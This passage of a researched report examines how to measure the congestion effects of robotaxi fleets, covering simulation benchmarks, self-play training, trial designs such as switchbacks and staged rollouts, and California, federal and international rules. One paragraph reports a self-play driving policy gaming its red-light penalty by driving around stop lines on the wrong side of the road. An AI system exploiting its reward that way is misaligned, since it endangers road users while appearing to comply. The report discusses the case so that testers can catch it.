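The rule-based controllers collided less often partly because they read the exact positions and speeds of other cars from the simulator, while the learned policies had to work them out from sensor data. Alpamayo's collision score converts to about three collisions per kilometre. A policy that collides that often is failing at basic driving in this simulator, and it would presumably disrupt traffic whatever share of cars used it. Even the IDM cars collided about once every 7 kilometres, far more often than human drivers do.

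To check whether rendered images mislead a driving model, the team gave a model called OneVL real and rendered images of the same scenes and compared the paths it planned. The paths differed by 0.8 metres on average over five seconds and by 2.1 metres at the end. But the policies the team scored did not include OneVL, and they may cope better or worse with rendered images.

Dong and colleagues also don't report a run in which BasicAgent drove every car, so we can't tell whether replacing it in 30% of them made traffic better or worse. They don't report how a single copy of each policy did in the same 48 scenarios either. LEAD's Bench2Drive results come from different roads, so unfamiliar roads could explain part of its low score.

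Each published score averages two deployments, one where the policy drives 30% of cars and one where it drives all of them. LEAD's 54.2 could come from about 70 at 30% and 38 at 100%, or the reverse. Separate scores would still cover only those two penetration rates, so if a policy did well at 30% and badly at 100%, we wouldn't know whether it started doing badly at 35% or at 90%.

Some of the individual measures are hard to interpret too. LEAD's peak speed-loss score means that the worst follower lost about 5.5 times as much speed as the leader. A follower can't lose more speed than it has, so the leader must have slowed by less than a fifth of that follower's original speed. When the leader slows that little, any follower that stops for an unrelated reason will produce a high ratio. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio partly reflects how the cars were moving beforehand.

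UniAD had the steadiest speeds of the five controllers but completed only a third of its trips. Cars that crawl or stand still also have steady speeds, so a traffic jam can score well on this measure. The scoring formula also gives too little weight to increases in long delays, because it keeps extreme values from dominating the total. An increase in average delay from 1 minute to 2 lowers the delay score by 0.17, while an increase from 10 minutes to 20 lowers it by only 0.04, even though a city would care much more about the second increase.

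Ego2Flow's main contribution is its method, which counts everyone's delay and can run a learned policy in every car. Its first scores are weak evidence about robotaxis. They would be more informative if the team published them separately for each deployment and added a baseline.

### Many junctions, one penetration rate

*IntersectionZoo* (Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues, 2024) tests whether automated cars can reduce emissions at traffic lights. The benchmark models 16,334 junctions in ten American cities and varies the traffic, vehicles and weather to create about a million scenarios. Testers can set the share of automated cars from 0% to 100%, and the score includes emissions from human-driven cars. But the published results cover only the case where one third of cars are automated.

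Four standard learning algorithms did poorly when trained and tested on 282 junctions in Salt Lake City and, separately, on 621 in Atlanta. In both cities, many roads leading into junctions had higher emissions or lower throughput than with simulated human drivers alone. Policies trained in Salt Lake City also performed poorly in Atlanta. A good result at a few junctions is therefore weak evidence about a whole city.

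IntersectionZoo counts any emissions saving at a junction as zero if throughput there falls, to avoid rewarding policies that save fuel by holding traffic back. But a policy that changes nothing also scores zero, so the score doesn't measure how much harm a policy does by holding traffic back. The benchmark also assumes that traffic stays below saturation and treats each junction as a separate problem, which makes it a poor test of queues that spill back from one junction to the next. The routing benchmark URB covers whole street networks, but its policies choose only routes.

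### When copies train among copies

Some developers train a policy through self-play, in which one neural network drives every simulated car and learns from all their experience. Self-play therefore takes place at p = 100%, whereas a pilot on public roads takes place near 0%. *TerraZero* (2026) explains that the surrounding traffic improves along with the policy, so the training becomes harder without anyone designing new exercises.

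*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator in which one network controlled up to 150 road users at a time over a total of 1.6 billion kilometres. Each had its own randomly chosen reward weights, so some drove cautiously while others were likely to run red lights.

The team also ran a small fleet test in which an obstruction forced several motorway lanes to merge into one and the same policy drove every car. Early in training the cars crashed, and later only those on the right got through. After about 90 million kilometres of training, all of them did. This shows that the copies learned to merge with each other. However, the team scored only whether each car got past the obstruction and did not report delay or the number of cars per hour, so a policy could pass while causing a large capacity drop.

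In a longer simulation, with every car set to put safety first, the copies averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. That figure is weak evidence of how safe they would be among people, who may follow different conventions.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tested each driving policy among copies of itself and among replays of recorded human drivers. A policy trained only by self-play had collisions in 1.0% of cases among copies and 2.7% among replays. Adding 30 minutes of human driving to guide the training lowered these rates to 0.2% among copies and 2.0% among replays. Some collisions with replayed cars were unavoidable, because those cars follow their recorded paths and don't react to other cars. The rate of collisions that the policy caused among replays fell from 2.1% to 0.7%.

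A test in which every car is a copy can make a policy look safer than it is in mixed traffic. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, found a convention among copies that could explain such a difference. They trained a policy on a map of Tartu, Estonia, then set up 63 encounters between one copy on a main road and another on a side road, where it was supposed to give way. The copies never collided, but the main-road car gave way in 59% of encounters. Hiding the line that required the side-road car to yield changed the outcome in only one encounter.

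A human driver on the side road would expect to wait. If a copy of the policy on the main road also slowed down, both cars and everyone behind them would lose time. A copy on the side road might pull out and rely on a human driver on the main road to brake. When it drove among CARLA's own rule-based cars, the Tartu policy got stuck in 17% of scenarios. In some of these, it tried to overtake and met an oncoming car, and neither car moved out of the way.

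Self-play could still make Ego2Flow's comparison fairer. Most self-play policies receive exact positions, as Ego2Flow's rule-based controllers do, so neither would have an advantage in perception. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to policies that drive from images, so testers could separately measure how much perception errors add to delay.

### How realistic are the simulated people?

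When the policy drives only some of the cars, the result also depends on how the simulated human drivers behave. Simulations usually either replay recorded drivers or use rule-based ones, such as the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). According to *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), replayed drivers seem too aggressive because they never change course for anyone, while rule-based drivers are too accommodating. A policy that forces its way into small gaps could therefore look dangerous among replayed drivers and harmless among IDM drivers.

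Entrants in Waymo's challenge compete to build more realistic simulated road users. They receive about one second of recorded traffic and simulate 32 different versions of the next eight seconds, each with up to 128 road users. The score depends on how well these versions match what really happened on nine measures, including speed, distance to the nearest object and collisions. In 2023 the best entry scored 0.645, while a copy of the real recording scored 0.722, which the organisers treat as a practical maximum.

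Waymo has since changed the scoring, so scores from different years are not comparable. Cars that keep their speed and direction scored 0.287 in 2023 but 0.3985 on the 2025 version, according to *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026). SUMO, the rule-based simulator behind many fleet studies, scored 0.653 on the 2024 version, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025).

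A simulator with a high score can still be unsuitable for measuring delay, because queues take much longer than eight seconds to build. Suppose simulated drivers keep a headway of 2.1 seconds and real ones keep 2.0. The difference would be hard to notice in an eight-second clip, but over an hour a simulated lane would carry about 1,714 cars instead of 1,800. If 1,780 cars arrived in that hour, the simulated lane would end it with a queue of about 66 cars and the real lane with none. Testers should therefore also check that the simulator, with no automated cars in it, reproduces an ordinary day's queues and travel times on the same roads.

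Errors in recorded data can produce this kind of bias. Zhang and colleagues found too few short headways in Waymo's public dataset. They also compared the human drivers in that dataset with those in a 2005 study of three American junctions. After a light turned green, the fifth car in the queue crossed the line 2.17 seconds after the fourth in Waymo's data, compared with 1.89 seconds in the older study. At Waymo's headway, a lane would release 1,659 cars per hour of green light, 13% fewer than the 1,905 it would release at the older study's headway.

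A simulator trained on Waymo's data might therefore make human drivers too slow at junctions, which would make a cautious fleet look better by comparison. However, the datasets come from different places and years, and Waymo's includes only 70 cars in fifth position. Simulated drivers also have fixed habits, but real drivers may change theirs as they get used to a fleet.

### Adding the rare faults

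Ordinary simulated traffic will rarely include a fault that stops hundreds of cars at once. If such a fault occurs in one hour out of 5,000, a test of 96 randomly chosen hours has about a 2% chance of including one. Testers have to add these faults themselves by switching off the traffic lights across a district, cutting the data connection or closing a lane.

Simulations also have to model the servers and staff that support the cars, including the queue for remote assistance. Without that queue, each simulated car at a dark traffic light would get an immediate answer and drive on, and a blackout would look harmless. The blackout results should be reported separately, because averaging them with results from everyday driving would hide them.

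Shared faults that nobody anticipates are harder to find. In training, the Tartu policy lost reward whenever it crossed a stop line at a red light. The lines covered only the lanes leading into the junction, so the policy learned to steer some cars around them on the wrong side of the road. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues reviewed. They found it by running the policy in CARLA, which defines a violation differently. A test using the training simulator's definition would have missed the flaw, even though every copy had it. Testers should therefore use a simulator, or at least a set of scoring rules, that was not used in training.

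### Sweeping the penetration rate

In a penetration sweep, testers repeat the same scenario with the policy in a growing share of cars. The following results are invented. They show one district during the evening peak, with 20 runs at each share:

| Share running the policy | Average delay, fleet trips | Average delay, other trips | Average delay, all trips | Runs in which a queue blocked the next junction |
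|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 40 s | 40 s | 0 |
| 1% | 41 s | 40 s | 40 s | 0 |
| 5% | 41 s | 41 s | 41 s | 0 |
| 10% | 43 s | 42 s | 42 s | 1 |
| 20% | 49 s | 48 s | 48 s | 3 |
| 30% | 75 s | 78 s | 77 s | 9 |
| 40% | 140 s | 160 s | 152 s | 17 |

An operator with 1% of traffic could truthfully report that its cars cause no measurable delay. At 40% of traffic, the average trip takes almost two minutes longer than it would without the fleet, and people outside the fleet are delayed the most.

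A sweep needs enough runs to detect harm at low fleet shares. Suppose the average delay varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 seconds. The difference between two averages of 20 independent runs has a standard error of about 1.6 seconds, so the 2-second increase at a 10% share could be chance. Testers can reduce this noise by using the same 20 lists of trips at every share and comparing the results list by list.

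They also need enough shares to find where delay starts to climb. A straight line between the results at 1% and 40% would give a delay of about 95 seconds at 20%, twice the 48 seconds in the table. Here the sharp rise begins between 20% and 30%, so the next runs should cover 22%, 24%, 26% and 28%.

That turning point applies only to this district, this amount of traffic and this version of the policy. With more traffic, it would probably come at a lower share. It could also come at a lower share if the fleet's cars were all heading for the same stadium instead of being spread at random. Testers therefore need to vary the amount of traffic and the clustering of the fleet as well as its size, and repeat the sweep after any update that changes how the cars drive.

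Testing a policy at seven shares and three levels of demand, with 20 runs of each combination in all 48 Ego2Flow scenarios, would take 20,160 runs, compared with 96 if each scenario runs once in each deployment. Rendering camera images for every car in that many runs would take a lot of computing. Testers could start with a few runs at widely spaced shares and add more where delay begins to rise or queues begin to block junctions.

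## Testing fleet effects on public roads and what regulators ask for

The accuracy of a penetration sweep depends on how realistic its simulated drivers are, so testers eventually have to check its forecasts in real traffic. A randomised trial of individual cars can completely miss the fleet's effect on traffic.

### Why randomising cars fails

Suppose 1,000 cars cross a bridge every morning and each trip takes 20 minutes. Testers randomly assign 500 of the cars to a new policy that leaves longer gaps. A queue forms at the bridge and delays every car, so all 1,000 trips now take 22 minutes. Drivers lose about 33 hours in total that morning, but the testers report that the policy adds no delay because they find no difference between the two groups.

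The trial's estimated effect can even have the wrong sign. If the 500 cars also use the best lanes, their trips might take 21 minutes while the other cars' trips take 23. The policy then appears to save 2 minutes even though every car is slower than before.

A drug trial can compare patients because one patient's pill rarely affects another patient. Statisticians call it interference when treating one unit changes the outcome for others, and on a busy road it is almost unavoidable. Write T₁(p) for the average trip time of cars that run the policy when their share is p, and T₀(p) for the average of all other cars. The trial estimates

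T₁(0.5) − T₀(0.5)

but a city needs to know

[p × T₁(p) + (1 − p) × T₀(p)] − T₀(0)

which is the average trip with the fleet minus the average trip without it. In the bridge example that is 22 − 20 = 2 minutes. Adding more cars to the trial doesn't help, because the testers never observe T₀(0). They have to watch whole streams of traffic, some with the policy and some without.

### Switching the policy on and off

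One way to test fleet effects is to turn the policy on and off for every car at once. Hu and Wager (2022) study this design, called a switchback, in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*. A switchback handles interference between cars well, but effects from one period can carry over into the next.

Minnesota's ramp-meter shutdown resembled a switchback experiment with only one switch, so researchers had trouble separating its effect from that of the onset of autumn. A proper switchback switches between the two conditions many times in random order, which spreads bad weather and roadworks over both.

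On a road, carryover mostly means queues. Suppose a policy adds 2 minutes to every trip, but delay takes half an hour to build up after testers switch it on and half an hour to fade after they switch it off. If they alternate between on and off, they get these estimates:

| Time between switches | Estimate from all the data | Estimate without the first half hour | Data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.0 minute | 2.0 minutes | 50% |
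| 3 hours | 1.7 minutes | 2.0 minutes | 83% |

Hu and Wager show that, with carryover, the error in a standard switchback shrinks with the cube root of the trial's length, so halving the error takes a trial eight times as long. Without carryover, it would take a trial four times as long. Discarding the start of each period, which they call a burn-in, recovers most of the difference. Their result assumes that carryover fades quickly and steadily. The effects of a queue may well fade that way, but a commuter who has switched to another route might not come back for weeks. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes running a series of trials to find out how long carryover lasts.

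Testers could avoid most leftover queues by switching only at night, when the roads are clear. Each day then counts as one observation, however many cars they record. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) makes the general point that a switchback can produce many observations from few independent assignments. For example, suppose average delay in a district varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 60 seconds. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, testers would need roughly this many days, half with the policy on:

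| True effect on the average trip | Days needed |
|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 32 |
| 30 seconds | 126 |
| 10 seconds | 1,130 |
| 2 seconds | 28,300 |

Adjusting for weather and demand would reduce these numbers, but the last row, at more than a century of weekdays, would still be impractical.

The testers also have to decide what "off" means. If they withdraw the fleet, its passengers will drive, take a bus or stay at home, so the trial measures the effect of the whole service and not just the policy. The operator would also lose half its trips during the trial. If the cars instead keep running with an older policy or a different gap setting, the trial is cheaper and isolates the effect of the change, but it can't measure the fleet's total effect on traffic.

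*Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) warns that switchback designs may be unsuitable where carryover is large, regions interact in complex ways or switching is expensive. City traffic can have all three problems. A switchback is therefore better for testing a gap setting on one motorway than a new routing system for a whole city.

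### Randomising corridors and districts

Testers can also randomise by place, for example by running a new policy in ten randomly chosen districts and the old one in ten others for months. The result then includes lasting changes in habit, which would distort the next period's measurements if testers switched policies over time.

A trial that compares groups of districts needs many of them, and most cities have few that are alike. Suppose the change in average delay over the trial varies between districts with a standard deviation of 20 seconds. With ten districts in each group, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 9 seconds, so the trial would reliably detect only effects of about 25 seconds or more.

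Traffic also crosses district boundaries. If the policy adds 2 minutes inside its own districts and queues spilling over from them add half a minute in the others, the comparison gives 1.5 minutes. Testers can leave a buffer between districts or randomise long corridors that share little traffic, but either way they have fewer places to compare.

The two designs can be combined, with each district switching on and off on its own random timetable. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) develops such designs for online experiments and finds that they can gain precision while staying robust to carryover. Observing 20 districts for 60 days would yield 1,200 district-days, but these would provide less information than 1,200 independent observations because a storm slows all 20 districts on the same day.

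### Growing a fleet in stages

Operators already expand gradually, so the cheapest way to test fleet effects is to measure them as the fleet grows. A city and an operator might agree on stages in which the fleet makes up 2%, 4%, 8% and 16% of peak traffic in a district. They would also agree in advance on what would halt the expansion, such as a 15-second rise in average delay compared with similar districts, or more than ten fleet cars blocking lanes at once.

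Both sides have to fix the limits before seeing the results, or each will be tempted to reinterpret a bad month. The limits also have to allow for repeated checks. If each weekly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 26 weeks is 74%.

Expanding a fleet in stages gives weaker evidence about causes than a randomised trial, because other things that affect traffic change too. Over two years, a city opens bus lanes, loses offices and digs up streets, and the operator changes its software. Comparison districts help only if the same things happen there. As with staged software releases, a stage without problems is weak evidence that there are no rare faults.

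The design's main strength is that it limits harm. Drivers in a trial district have not volunteered and can't easily opt out, so a rule that halts fleet growth early protects them as well as the data. Simulating a range of fleet sizes can suggest where delay might start to climb, and the stages should be smallest around that point.

### Recording every vehicle on Interstate 24

All these trials require measurements of traffic outside the fleet. The best instrument for this on an American motorway is probably the camera system near Nashville that recorded the 100-car test. *I-24 MOTION* (Gloudemans, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the system's 276 high-resolution cameras, on 40 poles between 110 and 135 feet tall. They cover about 4.2 miles of a road that carries around 150,000 vehicles a day. Computer-vision software turns the video into a track for each vehicle, with its position, size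 and type.

Ordinary road detectors measure traffic only at fixed points, and phone data cover only some of the vehicles, so engineers have to estimate the rest. Drones can film all the traffic below them, but most can fly for less than an hour. The Nashville cameras can film all day. Stop-and-go waves there move backwards at 12 to 13 miles an hour, so researchers can follow one for about 20 minutes before it leaves the cameras' view.

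The system has faults that make delay harder to measure. Poles sway in strong winds, overpasses hide part of the road, and a crash damaged the equipment on one pole. The software also loses track of vehicles and records one car as several. For that reason, *Virtual trajectories for I-24 MOTION* (2023) judges the tracks unsuitable for analysing travel times or where trips begin and end. Researchers can still estimate a travel time by moving an imaginary car through the recorded speeds. If traffic moves at 60 miles an hour for two miles and at 15 for the next two, the car takes 2 + 8 = 10 minutes.

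Four miles of motorway also can't represent a city. Delay on city streets depends on junctions, parked cars and pedestrians. A driver held up by a robotaxi may turn into a street with no cameras, so testers would need sensors on the side streets as well.

### Data that only the operator has

Cameras can't tell which software a car is running or whether it is waiting for help. To link a change in traffic to a fleet, a city would need the operator's own records:

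| Record | What a city could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Each car's position and software version over time | The policy's share of traffic on each road, hour by hour |
| Time, place and length of each stop in a traffic lane | How much road the fleet blocked, and whether cars stopped together |
| Miles driven without a passenger | How much traffic the service adds |
| Help requests and waiting times | How close the support desk is to falling behind |

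Empty miles can add traffic even if every car drives perfectly. If a service drives half a mile empty for each mile with a passenger, and its passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, the same trips take 50% more vehicle-miles.

These records would also help to show how robotaxis affect congestion on an ordinary day. The stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan show that a fleet can block streets for hours, but they don't measure its average effect on a city's trips. At today's fleet sizes, that effect is probably too small to detect. In the two-route model described earlier, a selfish fleet with 1% of traffic added less than 2 seconds to other drivers' trips. That puts it in the last row of the table of trial lengths, where a trial would be impractically long. Researchers would have a better chance of detecting an effect where robotaxis gather, such as on the streets around a stadium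 after a match.

### What California requires

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for automated vehicles in April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls them the most comprehensive in the country. Before starting commercial service, a robotaxi company must drive 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. It must also describe its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury.

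California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* contains the rules for commercial services. They deal with fleet effects as follows:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Traffic flow | No test of delay or road capacity; approval depends on the risk of accident, death or injury |
| Mass stoppages | Quarterly reports on immobilised cars |
| Emergencies | Staff must answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds and direct the fleet away from an area within two minutes of a request |
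| Fleet size | Growth needs no new approval, but the DMV can cut the number of cars operating in an area |
| Software updates | No new approval unless the update adds, for example, a new type of road or more than 15 miles an hour of speed |

A company that won approval with 100 cars could expand to 5,000 in the same area without applying again. It must tell local authorities which roads it will use and when, but it does not have to say how many cars it will send. The safety case can mention the expected fleet size, but California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the last draft of the companion rules before adoption, lists this only as something a description "may include".

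The draft's reports on immobilised cars would leave out most of the long stops Waymo's cars made during the San Francisco blackout. Under the draft, a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. The cars eventually drove on by themselves after more than 96% of their long stops that evening, so over 1,500 stops would have gone unreported, however long they had blocked a lane.

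The California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilization Reporting Template* has a code for cars from one manufacturer that block a lane within 50 metres of each other. If 100 cars stopped at the same moment on 100 different roads, as could happen after a server failure, the code would not apply to any of them. An analyst could still find the pattern from the reported times and coordinates, but perhaps not until months later.

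The emergency rules respond more directly to past failures. During the blackout, a city employee waited 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline, whereas the new rules allow 30 seconds. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, describes another incident that the power to clear an area could prevent. Firefighters reached an overturned vehicle near a motorway ramp and found as many as five or six automated cars lined up nearby. They could not quickly confirm that the cars would stay still, so they had to build barriers to protect themselves and the injured.

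The two-minute limit applies only to sending the instruction, and the rules set no deadline for the last car to leave. Cars stuck in gridlock or cut off from their servers may be unable to comply. For remote assistance, the draft asks companies to describe response times, communication delays and training, but not the number of requests staff can handle at once, which determined how the blackout went.

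The DMV's power to shrink a fleet is the closest thing in the rules to a stopping rule. The department can act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, which the draft defines as a substantial likelihood of severe injury. Delay alone would not meet that definition. The department has more discretion in less urgent cases, but the rules set no level of delay or number of stoppages that would trigger a cut. The DMV imposed a restriction of this general kind in November, when it banned Waymo from freeways because of danger in work zones rather than congestion.

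### Federal and international rules

The US federal government does not approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can order recalls. NHTSA has begun to develop national standards for how competently automated cars must drive, along with new safety guidance and easier exemptions from existing standards. Depending on what NHTSA decides to measure, a competency standard could cover only how individual cars drive, not their combined effect on traffic.

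NHTSA has treated one fleet effect as urgent. In July 2026 its head, Jonathan Morrison, told developers to stop their cars from getting in the way of emergency crews, who don't bring extra people to move them, according to Transport Topics (2026). Federal exemption rules for unconventional vehicles also limit the size of some fleets, but the limit isn't based on how much traffic a city can absorb. BASENOR's *Trump Admin Orders NHTSA to Fast-Track National AV Rules* (2026) reports that the robotaxi company Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years under an exemption. Congress has not settled how to regulate self-driving cars. The main transport bill that a House committee passed in the spring did not include the SELF DRIVE Act, which would create a federal framework, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* (2026).

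The United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety throughout the product's life and show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible (UN News, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a parallel proposal that also requires a safety case and monitoring after deployment.

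According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on these elements than on strict tests with a pass mark. Under this approach, a manufacturer could include a penetration sweep in its safety case, and monitoring could detect mass stoppages. But the framework's stated aim is safety, so a regulator concerned about delay would probably have to ask for evidence of it separately.

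Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 judges safety against a careful and competent human driver, which is a standard for one car. The Act also requires ministers to consult the traffic authorities and emergency services likely to be affected before they grant a permit for a driverless passenger service. A city can use this consultation to raise concerns about congestion, but the requirement doesn't provide a test for measuring it.

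China has imposed the bluntest limit on fleet size by freezing expansion while officials reviewed safety, but it did so only after the Wuhan stoppage.

### Should regulators require a fleet test?

The case for a requirement is that a slow robotaxi delays the drivers behind it, who can't avoid it by choosing another service as its passengers can. The operator has no commercial reason to consider those drivers' time. It's also easier to act early, because a city can easily limit a fleet of 500 cars, while cutting one that thousands of households rely on would strand people.

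The most serious objection is that delay leads to deaths. By Waymo's figures, its cars have 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. Suppose a test requirement held back 1,000 cars for six months, and each would have driven 25,000 miles in that time. If all those miles had replaced human driving, the delay would have led to about 78 extra injury crashes. If a third of the miles were driven empty and replaced no human driving, the figure falls to about 46, including about three with a serious injury or death.

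That is a large loss if the test finds nothing. But a fleet that added 10 seconds to each of a million daily trips would waste about 500,000 hours in the same six months. The calculation also assumes that the cars wait in a depot until the test ends. If the fleet grew in stages, most of them would carry passengers while the city collected its data, and simulations could run before the cars were built.

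Cost is a weaker objection to requiring data than to requiring trials, because much of the data already exists. According to FindLaw, California law makes manufacturers continuously monitor the status of every car. But regulators have accepted that reporting can be excessive. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the state dropped a proposal to make operators of heavy automated trucks list every route, because the lists would become burdensome as services grew. The state also stopped collecting reports of every time a car left automated mode, because they gave little insight into safety. A fleet reporting requirement could fail in the same way if regulators demanded every record and nobody analysed them.

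Companies can also reasonably object that positions and help requests would show competitors where demand is strongest and where the software performs poorly. Detailed trip records could also identify passengers. A city could manage with less detailed data, such as the number of fleet cars on each road in each 15-minute period. According to LegiPlex's summary, a California bill from the 2023–24 session proposed letting transport authorities see the full reports on request and giving the public versions without trade secrets or personal information.

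Nobody checks whether another 10,000 private cars would jam a city before letting people buy them. A rule that tested only robotaxis could therefore keep them out even if they would improve traffic. A fair test would compare the fleet with the human traffic it replaces, including that traffic's crashes and jams. But a fleet is also easier to change than private traffic. Its operator can lengthen following gaps, reroute cars or withdraw them with one decision, whereas no one can change how 10,000 private motorists drive within a week. Regulators already examine some other large single sources of traffic, and many cities require a traffic study before a developer builds a stadium or shopping centre.

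A requirement could exempt small fleets, because a trial could hardly detect their effect. The threshold would have to depend on a fleet's share of traffic on particular roads at particular hours, not its citywide average.
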